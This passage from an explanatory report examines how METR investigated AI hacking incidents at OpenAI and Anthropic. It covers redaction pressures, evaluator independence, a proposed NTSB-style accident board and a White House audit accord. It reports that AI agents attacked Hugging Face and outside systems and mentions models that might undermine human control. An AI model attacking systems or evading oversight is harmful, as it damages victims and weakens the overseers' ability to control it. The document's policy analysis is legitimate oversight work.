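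After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the persistent model, which was behind most of the attack, and told METR that even OpenAI's researchers could not use it. This was sensible security, but it meant that nobody could rerun the model with the evidence changed, the method Anthropic used to correct its account of Mythos 5.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, and it withheld some context about how it trained and used the persistent model. METR states that, apart from redactions it marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

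METR also faced a subtler pressure. OpenAI gave feedback on emphasis and tone as well as on facts, and METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relations with companies also influenced the design of that earlier project, which gave participants a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without METR announcing it.

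METR contradicted OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, so the pressure to be invited back did not prevent disagreement. Readers cannot know what METR would have written without that pressure.

### Anthropic's broader agreement

Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would investigate its four hacking incidents on wider terms. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR may see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

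| | OpenAI inquiry | Anthropic inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, extendable |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI | Extends beyond the incidents |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, supplied by OpenAI | Wide access |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees free to share confidential information |
| Findings | Published 26 August | None apparently public by early December |

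The agreement had already led staff to find the fourth incident before Anthropic announced the arrangement. They found it while collecting transcripts for METR, because having to hand over a complete set of records made Anthropic check whether any were missing.

If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR may have extended the work or may still be writing it up. Until it publishes, outsiders cannot tell whether better access led to better answers, particularly about the cause in training that Anthropic could not find.

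In October Anthropic also gave METR continuing access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic requires them to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

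Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The company gave up the right to veto what they publish. It may remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

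These terms are much better than OpenAI's on paper. But on 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. It's unclear whether the October terms applied to this study. If they did, their narrow categories are wider than they sound.

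METR could at least say that the evidence was missing and list the important items it could not discuss. Readers therefore know how large the gap is, which they would not if Anthropic had silently edited the study.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and whatever authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

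The point about authority is the strongest of these. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. A bank can't remove those officials, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report. The social ties are real too, but in October METR still called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Such ties are also hard to avoid while most people who understand these models work for the companies or know somebody who does.

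Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, has a different worry. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't challenge that judgement or build standards from it, even if the evaluator has complete independence and access.

### What an accident board would add

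The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. Unlike METR, it can subpoena evidence and doesn't need a company's invitation to investigate. It can't fine anyone or write safety rules, and its conclusions about the cause of an accident can't serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Companies and their staff therefore have less to fear from being frank.

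The NTSB still needs the companies' expertise. The manufacturer and the airline normally join the investigation and help establish the facts, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. The NTSB does the analysis without the companies. An AI board could divide the work the same way. OpenAI's engineers would explain how their package server worked, and the board would decide whether the response to the June alert was reasonable.

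Confidentiality looks manageable, since the NTSB already handles trade secrets and the law forbids it to release cockpit recordings. Security is harder because an AI board would hold material that thieves would want, including transcripts that show how to break into real systems and perhaps the weights of a dangerous model. The board could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR does, and keeping only what it needs for its report.

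The board would also need AI to read the transcripts. METR's credits at OpenAI came to roughly $67,000 per day on site. Using the developer's own model would raise the same conflict METR faced, and sending the transcripts to a rival's model would expose the developer's secrets. A model with published weights, running on the board's own computers, would avoid both problems but might be less capable.

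Delay is the most serious drawback of an independent investigation. The NTSB often takes one to two years to finish a major investigation, and an AI company may train several new models in that time. However, the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and leaves the cause for later. Anthropic would have done well to do the same in July, when it could describe what its models had done but not why. The developer would still have to contain the harm and warn victims immediately, without waiting for any board.

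None of this would help with a latent failure if the board could act only after an accident. Aviation investigators usually start from a crash or a crew's report of a near miss. A board for AI would also need the power to open a case over something like a broken training rule, and to search records when nobody has reported anything.

### The auditors due by the end of December

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.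 By 31 January it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of the five commitments mentions investigating incidents. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check.

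The accord also leaves open who will check the auditors, a question Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells assessments of this kind and so has an interest in the answer.

Anthropic has promised more than the accord requires. Gyges quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committing the company to embedded evaluators who would "report incidents" as well as check its safety practices. But reporting an incident is less than investigating one, and the promise binds only Anthropic.

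An auditor normally checks that controls exist and that staff use them. At OpenAI in June 2026, an auditor would have found a monitoring tool that raised a correct alert and responders who traced it to the right test. To learn why the responders let the test continue, somebody would have had to question them and their managers, and the December commitments don't require a company to allow that.
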